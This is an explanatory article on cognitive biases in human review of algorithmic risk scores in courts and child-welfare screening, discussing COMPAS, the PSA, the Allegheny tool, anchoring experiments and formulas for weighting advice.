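# Cognitive biases in human review of algorithmic recommendations in courts and public agencies

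## What reviewers are shown, and the mental shortcuts they bring

Courts and public agencies use statistical tools to estimate risks, such as the risk of a new arrest or of harm to a child. The tools produce a score, which is a number or category. Some officials also receive a recommendation, an explicit suggestion of what to decide. The official who sees this output and makes the decision is the reviewer, and a decision that departs from the recommendation is an override. Since the 1970s, psychologists have shown that people who judge under uncertainty rely on mental shortcuts that lead to predictable errors. Researchers who study human review try to measure how much such errors distort what officials do with a score. They also have to distinguish these errors from the sensible use of good advice, since moving towards an accurate score is not in itself a mistake.

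### A sentencing hearing in Wisconsin

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a presentence report, the background document that courts order on a convicted person. It came with a printout from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, that showed three bars on a scale of one to ten for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. All three were high. The report also contained a warning against using the scores to set the severity of a sentence or to decide whether to imprison someone.

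The prosecutor still cited the bar chart of Loomis's COMPAS risk scores. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, the judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision, and the risk tools, which suggested he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court let it stand.

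Judgement can go wrong at several points in a hearing like this. The judge forms a first impression from the charges and the file; Loomis's judge found the prosecution's version of the shooting more consistent with the facts. The judge then has to work out what a bar near the top of the score's scale means. Next, the judge has to combine the score with the file, which already contains much of what went into the score, so an old conviction can count twice. Finally, the judge makes the decision and, if there is also a recommendation, chooses whether to follow or override it. Loomis's judge had no recommendation, only bars that could be considered or set aside. It is impossible to tell from this one case whether the bars changed the sentence, because nobody saw the same judge decide without them.

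### Three tools

The company Northpointe, now called Equivant, first developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) in 1998. Staff fill it in from the criminal file and an interview. The R Street Institute (2023), a think tank, lists its categories of input as criminal history, substance use, family, employment and education, and living situation, and notes that the company keeps the specifics secret. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools and judges, reports that outside attempts to reconstruct the formula suggest it is close to an ordinary weighted sum.

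It is easy to miss that a COMPAS score is a rank. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) explains that the software compares a person with a norm group of other offenders and reports a decile. Someone with a 4 looks less risky than about 60 percent of that group and more risky than about 30 percent. Deciles 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Each agency picks its norm group from several on offer (prison and parole, jail, probation, or a composite, with men and women separate), so the same answers can produce different deciles at different agencies. The guide warns that if the norm group consists of very violent people, a low decile for violence need not mean a low risk of violence.

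The reviewer sees a chart. Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk Assessment*, a sample printout, shows bars for violence, reoffending and failure to appear beneath the words low, medium and high. The guide sums up the crudest way to read such a chart as "Big bars, bad – little bars, good", which it calls simplistic but a good place to start. Probation and corrections staff use the results to plan supervision and treatment, and the judge makes the decision at sentencing.

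The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is public where COMPAS is secret. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures built it from about 750,000 cases in some 300 American jurisdictions, for the decision whether to release a defendant before trial. APPR's *How the PSA Works* (APPR, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, supports courts that use the tool) sets out the nine factors:

- age at the current arrest
- whether the current offence is violent
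- a pending charge at the time of the arrest
- a prior misdemeanour conviction
- a prior felony conviction
- a prior violent conviction
- a missed court date in the past two years
- a missed court date before that
- a prior sentence to incarceration

Each factor carries a fixed number of points. Four factors or combinations of factors produce a score from 1 to 6 for failure to appear in court, seven produce a score from 1 to 6 for a new arrest, and five produce a flag, present or absent, for a new violent arrest. APPR (2022) forbids courts to combine the three results or calculate them by hand, and requires every report to show the nine factors next to the results.

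The PSA makes no recommendation. APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment* explains that each jurisdiction writes its own release conditions matrix, a grid that matches scores to suggested conditions of release. Judges in different jurisdictions can therefore see different suggestions for defendants with identical scores. The judge usually also knows the facts of the case, the strength of the evidence, and the defendant's housing, work and family ties. The judge may hear from both lawyers and has the final say.

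When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call screener and a supervisor decide whether to send an investigator. Since 2016 the screener has had a score from 1 to 20, produced by the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, as well as the caller's account. The county's Department of Human Services reports that the developers started from 800 pieces of administrative data per referral. The sources include jail, juvenile probation and behavioural health records. According to the department's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), the tool's second version added birth records and dropped records of public benefits.

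The model estimates the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score more loosely, as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm". Removal and harm are different events, just as an arrest and a crime are, so a reviewer who confuses them misreads the score even without any cognitive bias.

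What a screener sees in the Allegheny Family Screening Tool depends on the referral's score. If the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 is involved, the screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software sets the decision to "investigate" by default. If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, the screener sees "low-risk protocol" and the default is no investigation. In all other cases, the screener sees the number and there is no default. Supervisors can override either default. Staff followed 61 percent of the default investigations from December 2016 to November 2018, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). The investigator who later visits the family never sees the score.

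### How accurate the tools are

Researchers usually report accuracy as the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen person who later reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. In *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the range of AUCs in that review as 0.64 to 0.73. In *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022) found AUCs of 0.57 to 0.75 in independent studies with more than 500 people. They also found that small studies, and studies written or co-written by a tool's developers, tended to overestimate performance.

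An AUC of 0.70 means that when one person who had the predicted outcome is paired with one who did not, the tool gives the wrong person the higher risk score in three out of ten pairs (counting ties as half). It does not give a reviewer the risk for the person in the courtroom, though outcome rates at each score come closer. In *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) checked the PSA against nearly 11,000 felony cases in New Mexico. Among defendants with the lowest score for failure to appear, 90 percent came to court, compared with 48.5 percent of those with the highest. The AUC was 0.713 for that score, 0.678 for the new-arrest score and only 0.584 for the violence flag. About 87 percent of defendants with the flag had no new violent case before trial, compared with 95 percent of those without it, so a judge who treats the flag as a prediction of violence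 will be wrong about most of the people who have it.

COMPAS labels also need careful interpretation, because nearly half of the people rated "high risk" in a New York test had no new arrest. The state's Division of Criminal Justice Services tested the probation version and found rearrest rates of 16.9 percent for low-risk cases, 32.7 percent for medium and 53.8 percent for high.

For child welfare, the closest evidence comes from a California model that researchers based on Allegheny's. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 74.9 percent of the children in the model's top 7 percent later entered foster care, compared with 50.3 percent of an equally large group ranked highest by the checklist tool California already used.

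People describe much the same figures very differently. Northpointe's guide calls an AUC of 0.70 to 0.75 "moderate to strong", while Fazel and colleagues rate sentencing tools overall as poor to moderate. The Pretrial Justice Institute, an advocacy group that once supported pretrial tools, later dismissed them as "very weak guesses". Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, reply that the tools should be compared with a judge who has no tool and usually only a few minutes per case, and that decades of research favour statistical prediction over unaided judgement. That is the right comparison, but the evidence is less settled for judges than for prediction in general. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed results, partly because judges know things about a case that aren't in any database, and partly because courts never learn what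 a detained defendant would have done if free.

### Anchoring, framing and availability

A heuristic is a mental shortcut for reaching a judgement from part of the available information. A bias is a tendency for the judgements of many people, or of one person over many cases, to err in the same direction instead of scattering around the right answer. A heuristic can produce a bias, but does not always do so. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made both terms famous with their 1974 paper in *Science*, "Judgment under Uncertainty".

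Anchoring is the pull of a number seen beforehand on a later numerical judgement. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw a 10, and 45 in the group that saw a 65. The estimates differed by 20 points and the anchors by 55, a ratio of 0.36, which researchers call the anchoring index. The number on the wheel was obviously irrelevant to the question, but a risk score does carry information, so a judge who shifts towards it may be anchoring, learning, or both.

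A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by how the same information is presented. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One group could save 200 people for certain, or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. In that group, 72 percent took the sure option. A second group was given the same options described as deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group took the sure option. The New York figures for COMPAS can also be framed in two ways, since 54 percent rearrested and 46 percent not rearrested describe the same group of people. The Allegheny screen allows different framings too, because it shows a number for some referrals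 and a phrase for others.

Availability means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In 1973, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, occurs more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter. But words that begin with K are much easier to think of than words with K in the middle, and 105 of the 152 people judged the first position more common for most of the letters. The shortcut often works, because common things are usually easier to recall. It fails when something other than frequency makes an example memorable. A hotline supervisor, for example, might remember a child who died after a decision not to investigate more easily than the many families who were fine after the same decision.

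Automation bias means following automated advice when other evidence at hand shows that it is wrong, or failing to look for such evidence. *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases* (Vakali and Tantalaki, 2024) classifies it under anchoring. The two overlap and can look identical from outside, because both can lead to a decision that is too close to a wrong score. But their causes differ. Anchoring occurs even with a number nobody trusts, such as one from spinning a wheel, whereas automation bias comes from relying on the machine. Automation bias can also occur with no number at all, for instance when a screener leaves a default in place without reading the caller's account.

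Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or prior belief. A judge might accept a high score for one defendant but question the same score for another whose background does not fit the stereotype of a criminal. Availability can contribute to selective adherence, since a stereotype brings examples to mind easily. The direction of the error depends on the defendant, whereas anchoring alone would pull both judgements towards the score.

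### Do shortcuts make for bad decisions?

Researchers in Kahneman's tradition compare people's answers with the rules of logic and probability, and mostly find errors. Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, has argued since the 1990s that this is the wrong test. He says a heuristic should be judged by how well it predicts in the environment where people use it, and that a simple rule can predict better there than a complicated one.

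The standard example is a rule called "take the best". To guess which of two things scores higher on some measure, a person checks the most reliable cue, stops if it separates them, and otherwise moves on to the next. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared this rule with multiple regression, which weighs all the cues together, on 20 sets of real data. Regression fitted the original data slightly better. On new data, "take the best" got 71 percent of the comparisons right using an average of 2.4 cues, while regression got 68 percent right using 7.7. Regression has more weights to estimate, and some of them end up fitting noise. The pattern is similar in crime prediction, where Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find only mixed evidence that machine learning improves on older, simpler formulas.

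*Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (Dhami, 2003) tested two models of how judges in two courts made bail decisions. In the first, judges weigh and combine all the relevant information, as due process would require. In the second, called the matching heuristic, they check at most a few cues in a fixed order and base the decision on a single cue. The heuristic predicted the judges' decisions better in both courts. The cues that mattered were earlier decisions by the police, the prosecution and the previous bench, and Dhami called this "passing the buck".

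This result supports Gigerenzer's account of how judges think, but it doesn't show whether they decided well. Dhami compared the models with the judges' decisions, not with what defendants did after release, and the earlier decisions the judges relied on had no significant relation to the characteristics of the case. *Simply criminal*, a study of how burglars guess whether anyone is at home, also found that the matching heuristic fitted their choices better than a model that weighs every cue. The cue the burglars relied on most, though, a vehicle at the house, was also the best real predictor of occupancy.

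Dhami's result may not hold for judges in general. Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, made a similar comparison using 639 traffic-court files and did not find the simple rule superior. Dhami and Belton, in *On getting inside the judge's mind*, also describe standing objections to this whole line of research: many studies do not observe judges deciding real cases, and models that pool many judges may not describe how any one of them thinks.

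Kahneman's and Gigerenzer's followers still disagree about how often mental shortcuts fail, but for a reviewer who is shown a score, the answer depends largely on the quality of the cue. A judge who defers to a score repeats its errors, just as Dhami's judges repeated those of the police. The PSA's court-appearance score does at least track the outcome in New Mexico. A judge who relied on it alone would be using a better cue than the ones Dhami found, but would gain much less from relying on the violence flag.

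## How to tell bias from sensible use of a score

How far a reviewer should move towards a score depends on how accurate the score is and how accurate the reviewer is without it. A judge whose own predictions of missed court dates are often far off will usually do better by shifting towards a decent score, while one who predicts well unaided should shift less. A shift alone is therefore not evidence of bias. A researcher also has to show that the reviewer moved too far or should have ignored the number entirely.

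### How far to move

Psychologists measure the shift with a simple procedure. A participant makes an estimate, sees some advice, and then makes a final estimate. The weight on advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant covers:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the participant adopted it. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 30 percent chance of missing court, sees a score that corresponds to 60 percent, and settles on 48 percent. The judge moved 18 of the 30 points between the first estimate and the score, so the weight is 0.6.

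Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, worked out the best weight for a person and an adviser who err independently of each other and without leaning in either direction. They describe each one's accuracy by its error variance, which is the average squared error. If the final estimate gives the tool a weight of w, its error variance is

(1 − w)² × human error variance + w² × tool error variance

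and this is smallest when

w = human error variance / (human error variance + tool error variance)

If the variance is 3 for the person and 1 for the adviser, for example, the advice should get a weight of 0.75. If the variances are equal, it should get 0.5.

The same move to 48 percent can be too small or too large, depending on how accurate the judge and the tool are. Suppose the judge's typical error (the square root of the error variance) is 20 points and the tool's is 10. The variances are 400 and 100, so the best weight on the tool's estimate is 0.8, and the judge should have gone up to 54 percent. If the judge's typical error is instead 15 points and the tool's is 20, the variances are 225 and 400. The best weight is then 0.36 and the best estimate is about 41 percent, so the judge moved too far.

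A judge who moves too far toward the score can still predict better than one who ignores it. In the case where the tool is worse than the judge, the judge's typical error is 15 points without the score, 12 at the best weight and about 13.4 at a weight of 0.6, which is too high. In the case where the tool is better, a weight of 0.6 gives a typical error of 10 points, the same as the tool alone.

The formula fits courts imperfectly. A judge and a tool that both draw on the same criminal record will tend to be wrong about the same people. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the tool falls from 0.36 to about 0.23 when the judge is more accurate, and rises from 0.8 to 1 when the tool is more accurate, because the weaker estimate then adds less new information. No weighting corrects the error if the judge and the tool both overestimate everyone's risk by the same amount.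 A COMPAS decile is also a rank, so a judge has to convert it into a probability before combining it with another estimate.

Reviewers also have to guess how accurate they are compared with the tool. Bednarik and Schultze show that a person who is exactly as accurate as an adviser, but believes the adviser's error variance is three times their own, gives the advice a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.5. They find that taking the plain average is safer when the difference in accuracy is small or hard to detect.

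In experiments, most people move too little toward the advice they receive. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) says that someone who gets advice from a randomly chosen peer should generally give it a weight of 0.5, but people usually give it 0.30 to 0.35. *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017) reports that the evidence favours two explanations: people know the reasons for their own opinion better than the reasons for the advice, and they overrate their own judgement. There is less support for another explanation, that people anchor on their own first estimate.

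Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, then showed them all the same advice, 163 pounds. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from other people. The true answer was 164 pounds, so both groups would have been more accurate if they had simply adopted the advice. In another experiment, 70 American national security professionals gave advice less weight than 301 lay participants did. When the advice came from an algorithm, this made the professionals' forecasts less accurate, though the comparison covered only three forecasts.

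The average weight a judge gives to scores can hide differences between cases. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which the weight people gave to advice depended on how far it was from their first estimate. The weight a judge gives to scores close to the judge's own view may therefore be a poor guide to the weight the judge gives to surprising ones.

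### Error pass-through and the anchoring index

Suppose a clerk's typing mistake raises a score from 60 to 70 percent. A judge who gives the score a weight of 0.8 will end up 8 points higher than without the mistake. The error pass-through, the share of an error in the score that reappears in the human decision, is 0.8. But 0.8 was the best weight for a judge whose typical error is 20 points and a tool whose typical error is 10, and this judge had no way of knowing about the typing mistake. Anyone who makes good use of an accurate score will pass on most of its hidden errors, so passing them on is not evidence that the judge is biased, though it is a reason to check the scores.

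The anchoring index, which was 0.36 for the wheel of fortune, has this general form:

anchoring index = (average estimate of high-anchor group − average estimate of low-anchor group) / (high anchor − low anchor)

*Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, by Jacowitz and Kahneman, sets out a standard way to choose anchors. A separate group first answers the questions without seeing an anchor. The 15th and 85th percentiles of its answers then become the low and high anchors, which lets researchers compare the anchoring effect across questions on very different subjects.

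If two groups would make the same estimates without seeing a number, and they give the same weight to the number they see, then the anchoring index, the error pass-through and the average weight on advice are all equal. Only the index requires neither a first estimate from each participant nor a score with a known error. Each of the three shows bias only when compared with the best weight. The best weight for a wheel of fortune is zero, so the entire weight of 0.36 that people gave it was bias. For the judge with a typical error of 15 points and the tool with a typical error of 20, the best weight on the tool's score was 0.36.

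### What an experiment has to show

Researchers can secretly alter a score and see whether decisions change, as Michelle Vaccaro and Jim Waldo did in an experiment on predicting reoffending. A change shows that the score influences people and that its errors carry over into their judgements. It doesn't show that they are biased, because a rational person who trusted the score would also have changed their judgement.

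A number that participants know to be random gives much clearer evidence of bias. Chapman and Johnson (2000), in *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, write that the influence of an uninformative anchor "is clearly a bias", since nobody can defend it as the use of relevant information. Participants often assume that an experimenter has a reason for mentioning a number, and can sensibly treat it as a hint. They can hardly do so when the number comes from their own telephone number, as in an experiment on the year of Attila the Hun's defeat, or from dice, as in a well-known study of sentencing by legal professionals. The drawback is that a score that looks authoritative may sway a judge more or less than dice do.

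When numbers are informative, researchers can instead vary the order in which people see the information. Chapman and Johnson cite an experiment in which people quickly estimated either 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same product written in ascending order. The answers differed because people gave too much weight to the numbers they saw first. Researchers could similarly show a score to some judges before the file and to others after it. Both groups would have the same information, so a systematic difference in their final estimates would mean that at least one group had made a mistake, however accurate the score was.

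The remaining option is to give reviewers advice that the file contradicts. Suppose a score counts two missed court dates, and the file shows that both belong to another man with the same name. A reviewer who accepts the score unchanged has made an error, even if the tool is generally excellent. The contradiction has to be visible to the reviewer. Following advice that turns out to be wrong doesn't by itself show bias, because anyone who sensibly follows a tool that is right 80 percent of the time will accept many of its mistakes.

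The researcher may also know things about the advice that the participants do not. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter on advice-taking, points out that the best weight to give advice can differ between the researcher's point of view and the participants'. Participants who believe a false statement about a tool's accuracy may give its advice far too much weight by the researcher's standard but a reasonable weight by their own.

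### Deferring to advice and being pulled by an anchor

Jason Collins raises this problem in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (2025), which criticizes two experiments by Rastogi and colleagues. They asked people to predict whether students would pass a class and told them that an AI model was 85 percent accurate. In the second experiment, its true accuracy was about 60 percent. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its predictions did worse than those who worked alone, and Rastogi and colleagues attributed this to anchoring bias.

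Collins objects that deferring to advice and adjusting insufficiently from an anchor are "two distinct processes". A person who defers accepts the AI's answer unless there is a clear reason not to, while a person who anchors starts from the AI's number and stops adjusting too soon. A researcher who can see only whether people agreed with the AI can't tell the two apart. Collins thinks the AI's prediction is better understood as a prior, a starting belief whose strength depends on what people have heard about the source. Participants who had been told "85 percent" had good reason for a strong prior. He also notes that when the AI was right, participants who saw its predictions did much better than those working alone. Conditions that made people less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow correct ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

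Participants could see three facts about each student that the AI lacked, including hours of study, and a careful participant might have used these to catch some of its mistakes. Collins therefore goes too far in saying that participants could have avoided losing accuracy on the AI's mistakes only by ignoring it completely in those cases. Average accuracy doesn't show whether people overlooked useful evidence in the extra facts or whether there was little to find.

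The distinction can be tested, because if people only ever defer, a number they regard as worthless should have no effect on them. Hütter and Fiedler (2019), in *Advice taking under uncertainty*, presented the same numbers either as advice or as arbitrary anchors in four experiments. People gave the anchors less weight, as Collins would expect, but still moved towards them. How far they moved was related to their confidence only when the number came as advice, which suggests that they didn't regard the anchors as information. So there do seem to be two processes, and one operates even when there is nothing to defer to. A judge who sees a risk score could be subject to both at once. In these experiments, unlike those of Logg and colleagues, it made no difference whether the advice supposedly came from a person or a computer.

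Collins's description of anchoring as insufficient adjustment is less secure. Chapman and Johnson report that people's estimates shift even before they are asked for a number. Jacowitz and Kahneman set their low anchor so that 15 percent of the unanchored group's answers fell below it. Of the people asked whether the true value was above or below that anchor, many more than 15 percent said below. The anchor had lowered their idea of the answer before they had anything to adjust. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, also found no evidence that people adjust in one direction away from an anchor.

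Chapman and Johnson prefer the explanation that an anchor brings to mind information that agrees with it. In one of their experiments, people compared apartments after seeing a high or low number. Those who saw a high number spent more time on the apartments' good features, and those who saw a low one spent more time on the bad features. If judges do the same, a high risk score could lead them to notice the aggravating details in a file and pass over the mitigating ones. They might then believe they had reached their view from the file alone. In the research Chapman and Johnson review, most participants said the anchor hadn't influenced them, but they still showed an anchoring effect. So the Loomis judge's assurance that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS is weak evidence, even if it was sincere.

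Collins argues more broadly that people usually rely on statistical advice too little. He reanalysed an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which participants used a forecasting model. Those who could change ten of the model's forecasts made them worse on average, while those who could adjust every forecast slightly did about as well as the model. He also cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in which people working with AI usually did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. That result is consistent with his claim, but relying on AI too much could also produce it. Logg and colleagues' finding that people gave advice low weight supports his claim better.

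Whether the claim carries over to courts depends on the tools. Collins assumes that the algorithm is normally more accurate than the person, which is less certain when the person is a judge. The right weight for a pretrial tool might be well above or well below what judges now give it, depending on how well they predict without it.

### Why court records are hard to read

To measure how well judges predict, researchers would like to compare past decisions with what defendants went on to do, but for many defendants the relevant outcome is missing. A court learns whether a released defendant returns for trial, but nobody can observe whether a detained one would have. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes it to using data produced by the decision system under evaluation. *Bridging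 Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that it arises wherever officials screen people in or out. In child protection, for instance, no one sees what would have happened at home to a child who was placed in foster care.

Judges see things that aren't in the data, so it is risky to fill the gap by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score. If a judge releases the high-scoring defendants who have a supportive family in the courtroom and detains the others, those released will do better than the detained would have. The judge's overrides will then look worse or better than they were, depending on which group a researcher starts from. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes another approach, which is to assume a bad outcome whenever several decision-makers consistently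 reject a case. This would be a poor way to look for bias, because it would count a prejudice shared by all the judges as correct prediction.

The other obstacle is that judges have aims besides prediction, which economists call omitted payoffs. At sentencing, a judge may imprison a low-risk offender because the crime was serious, or to deter others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that judges can disagree about which error is worse, detaining someone who would have been harmless or releasing someone who commits a crime. A strict judge and a lenient one might therefore agree on a defendant's risk and still decide differently. An override that looks like a misjudgment of risk may instead reflect the judge's other aims or view of which error is worse.

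Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, reduced both problems. They studied bail decisions in which the law restricted judges to considering pretrial risks, so other aims were less likely to affect the decisions. They also used the way courts assign cases. If cases are assigned more or less at random, each judge's defendants should be similar on average to the other judges' defendants, so differences in release rates must come from the judges.

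Suppose two judges each see 100 such defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 10 miss court. If the lenient judge would also release people like the strict judge's 70, the 20 additional releases account for 8 missed dates, a rate of 40 percent. That rate estimates how often the defendants whom only the strict judge detained would have missed court. If the strict judge also released a group in which 60 percent miss court, that judge was detaining the wrong people, and general strictness can't explain it. Kleinberg and colleagues found something similar on a large scale. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recount, stricter judges took the additional defendants they detained from the whole range of predicted risk, rather than in order of risk.

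The method works only if cases reach judges as if at random. *The causal impact of bail on case outcomes for indigent defendants* (2017) makes this assumption and measures a judge's leniency as the rate of release without bail for a given type of crime, relative to other judges in the region. Researchers can check the assumption by comparing the characteristics of each judge's cases. *How Eviction Court Governs* (2026), a study of Philadelphia's eviction court, did so and found clear imbalances when it compared cases within the same courtroom and month, week or day. Balance improved only in a much narrower comparison that covered less than a third of the cases. The study therefore doesn't treat differences between judges there as the result of clean random assignment.

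Even when cases are assigned to judges at random, researchers can't observe how defendants whom the most lenient judge would detain would have behaved if released. Kleinberg and colleagues had to try out different assumptions about these defendants. Ashesh Rambachan later used the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges care about. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan estimated that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. That estimate includes mistakes from any cause. To learn how much a score increases or reduces them, researchers need comparable cases that judges decided with and without the score.

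## Anchoring by arbitrary numbers in legal judgement

Experimenters can test for anchoring by giving participants case files that differ in only one number, such as the sentence a prosecutor requests. Court records rarely contain cases matched this closely. Because the facts and the law are the same for every participant, researchers can interpret the results without knowing the correct sentence.

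### The loaded dice

*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) reports four studies with legal professionals in Germany. In the first, according to the review *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006), a journalist with no standing in the case asked judges whether the sentence in a rape case would be higher or lower than a given number, either one year or three years. The judges' sentences moved towards the number in the question.

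The participants in the second study were judges and prosecutors at a training conference, with an average of thirteen years' experience. They read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time, along with the relevant passages of the penal code. They saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, and were told that the number was random and reflected no legal expertise. Participants said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and then passed sentence as if they were the judge. Their decisions ranged from acquittal to twelve months on probation, and sentences were higher in the group that saw the nine-month demand.

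In the third study, participants threw dice and wrote the result on their own questionnaire as the prosecutor's demand. This addressed the possible objection that participants hadn't believed the instructions. The dice were loaded to give a three or a nine. These participants were junior lawyers with some initial experience of criminal cases, although Englich's review sometimes calls them judges because they played that role. Afterwards, 79 percent said the number was irrelevant to their decision, but those who threw a nine still gave higher sentences than those who threw a three.

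This is strong evidence that an arbitrary number can affect a legal judgement, but the setting differed from a courtroom in ways that may have strengthened the effect. About a fifth of the junior lawyers didn't call the number irrelevant, so some of them may have treated it as a hint. It also appeared on the form as a prosecutor's demand, which judges are used to taking seriously. Participants in these studies also had to evaluate the number before sentencing. *Combined Anchoring* (Imhoff and Nickolaus, 2021) points out that no real judge has to do this with an irrelevant number, and that in earlier work by Englich the effect could disappear without that step. However, in *Inkaro efekto pasireiškimas skiriant laisvės atėmimo bausmę* (Jasudaitė, 2022), a Lithuanian master's thesis, 122 law students gave similar sentences whether or not they first had to compare their answer with the anchor.

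In their fourth study, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack looked for the cause by testing how readily arguments against the defendant came to mind after a high or a low sentencing demand. They came to mind more readily after the high demand. The number seemed to have changed which parts of the case people thought about, as well as the sentence they chose.

### Three explanations

Psychologists disagree about how an anchor works, and the main theories make different predictions about a reviewer who reads a risk score.

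The oldest explanation is insufficient adjustment. A person starts at the anchor and, if it seems implausible, moves away from it step by step, stopping at the first value that seems acceptable. Suppose a judge would accept anything from four to seven months for the shoplifter. The judge would stop at seven months when starting from nine, but at four when starting from three, so the starting point alone accounts for the three-month gap. On this theory, a reviewer who reads a very high score will end near the top of the range that the file allows, and will stay closer to the score when there is little time.

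Chapman and Johnson prefer the selective accessibility explanation, in which a person first considers whether the anchor could be right and searches memory for reasons it might be. Even if the person then rejects the anchor, those reasons still come to mind easily when the person forms an estimate. On this theory, a high score changes the reviewer's actual view of the defendant. Extra time wouldn't necessarily help, since the reviewer could spend it finding more facts that fit the score.

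According to the scale distortion account, an anchor changes how large other numbers seem without changing the person's beliefs. A judge who thinks the shoplifter deserves a fairly mild sentence has to express that opinion in months. Six months seems mild to a judge with nine months in mind but harsh to one with three in mind, who therefore gives a lower number for the same opinion. If this account is right, a high score will raise the probability estimate that a reviewer writes down but won't affect a choice between release and detention, because the reviewer's view of the defendant hasn't changed. Selective accessibility predicts that both will change.

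Experiments on personal injury claims partly support both sides of that dispute. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Chapman and Bornstein in which a larger demand from the plaintiff increased the damages but not the perceived severity of the harm. This fits scale distortion. Englich cites the same work and a later study for a different result, that a larger demand also raised the judged probability that the defendant had caused the injury. A change in the meaning of dollar amounts can't easily explain that. Scale distortion also doesn't easily explain why an anchor still works after people have answered a dozen other questions on the same scale, since each new number should reset the scale.

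According to the selective accessibility theory, an anchor makes matching ideas more accessible, so people should recognize words associated with high values faster after a high anchor. Jasudaitė describes a series of experiments by Harris and colleagues that failed to confirm this prediction. Röseler and colleagues regard the theory as falsified. This casts doubt on the explanation Englich, Mussweiler and Strack gave for their results, but not on the sentences their participants gave.

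### Does time help people move away from an anchor?

Röseler and colleagues then tested the oldest theory. In their formal version, the distance a person has moved from the anchor is the size of each step multiplied by the number of steps completed. A person with less time completes fewer steps and should end up closer to the anchor. They looked for this effect in four studies with 898 participants in total, all preregistered, meaning they published their plans before collecting the data.

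In the first study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a hint that was either twice or half the true length. Half of the participants had a two-minute limit, which cut the median time from 266 seconds to 124. The hints had a large anchoring effect, with estimates averaging about 1,570 km longer after high hints than after low ones. The effect was nearly the same with the time limit (1,629 km) as without it (1,507 km), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

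The second study gave people between 4 and 22 seconds to mark the distance between two cities on a line. Time again made no difference, and estimates moved away from the anchors, not toward them. In the third, participants chose between two possible counts of letters in a grid and showed no anchoring. The fourth used standard anchoring questions with a time limit on each. Participants showed anchoring, but more time did not reduce it.

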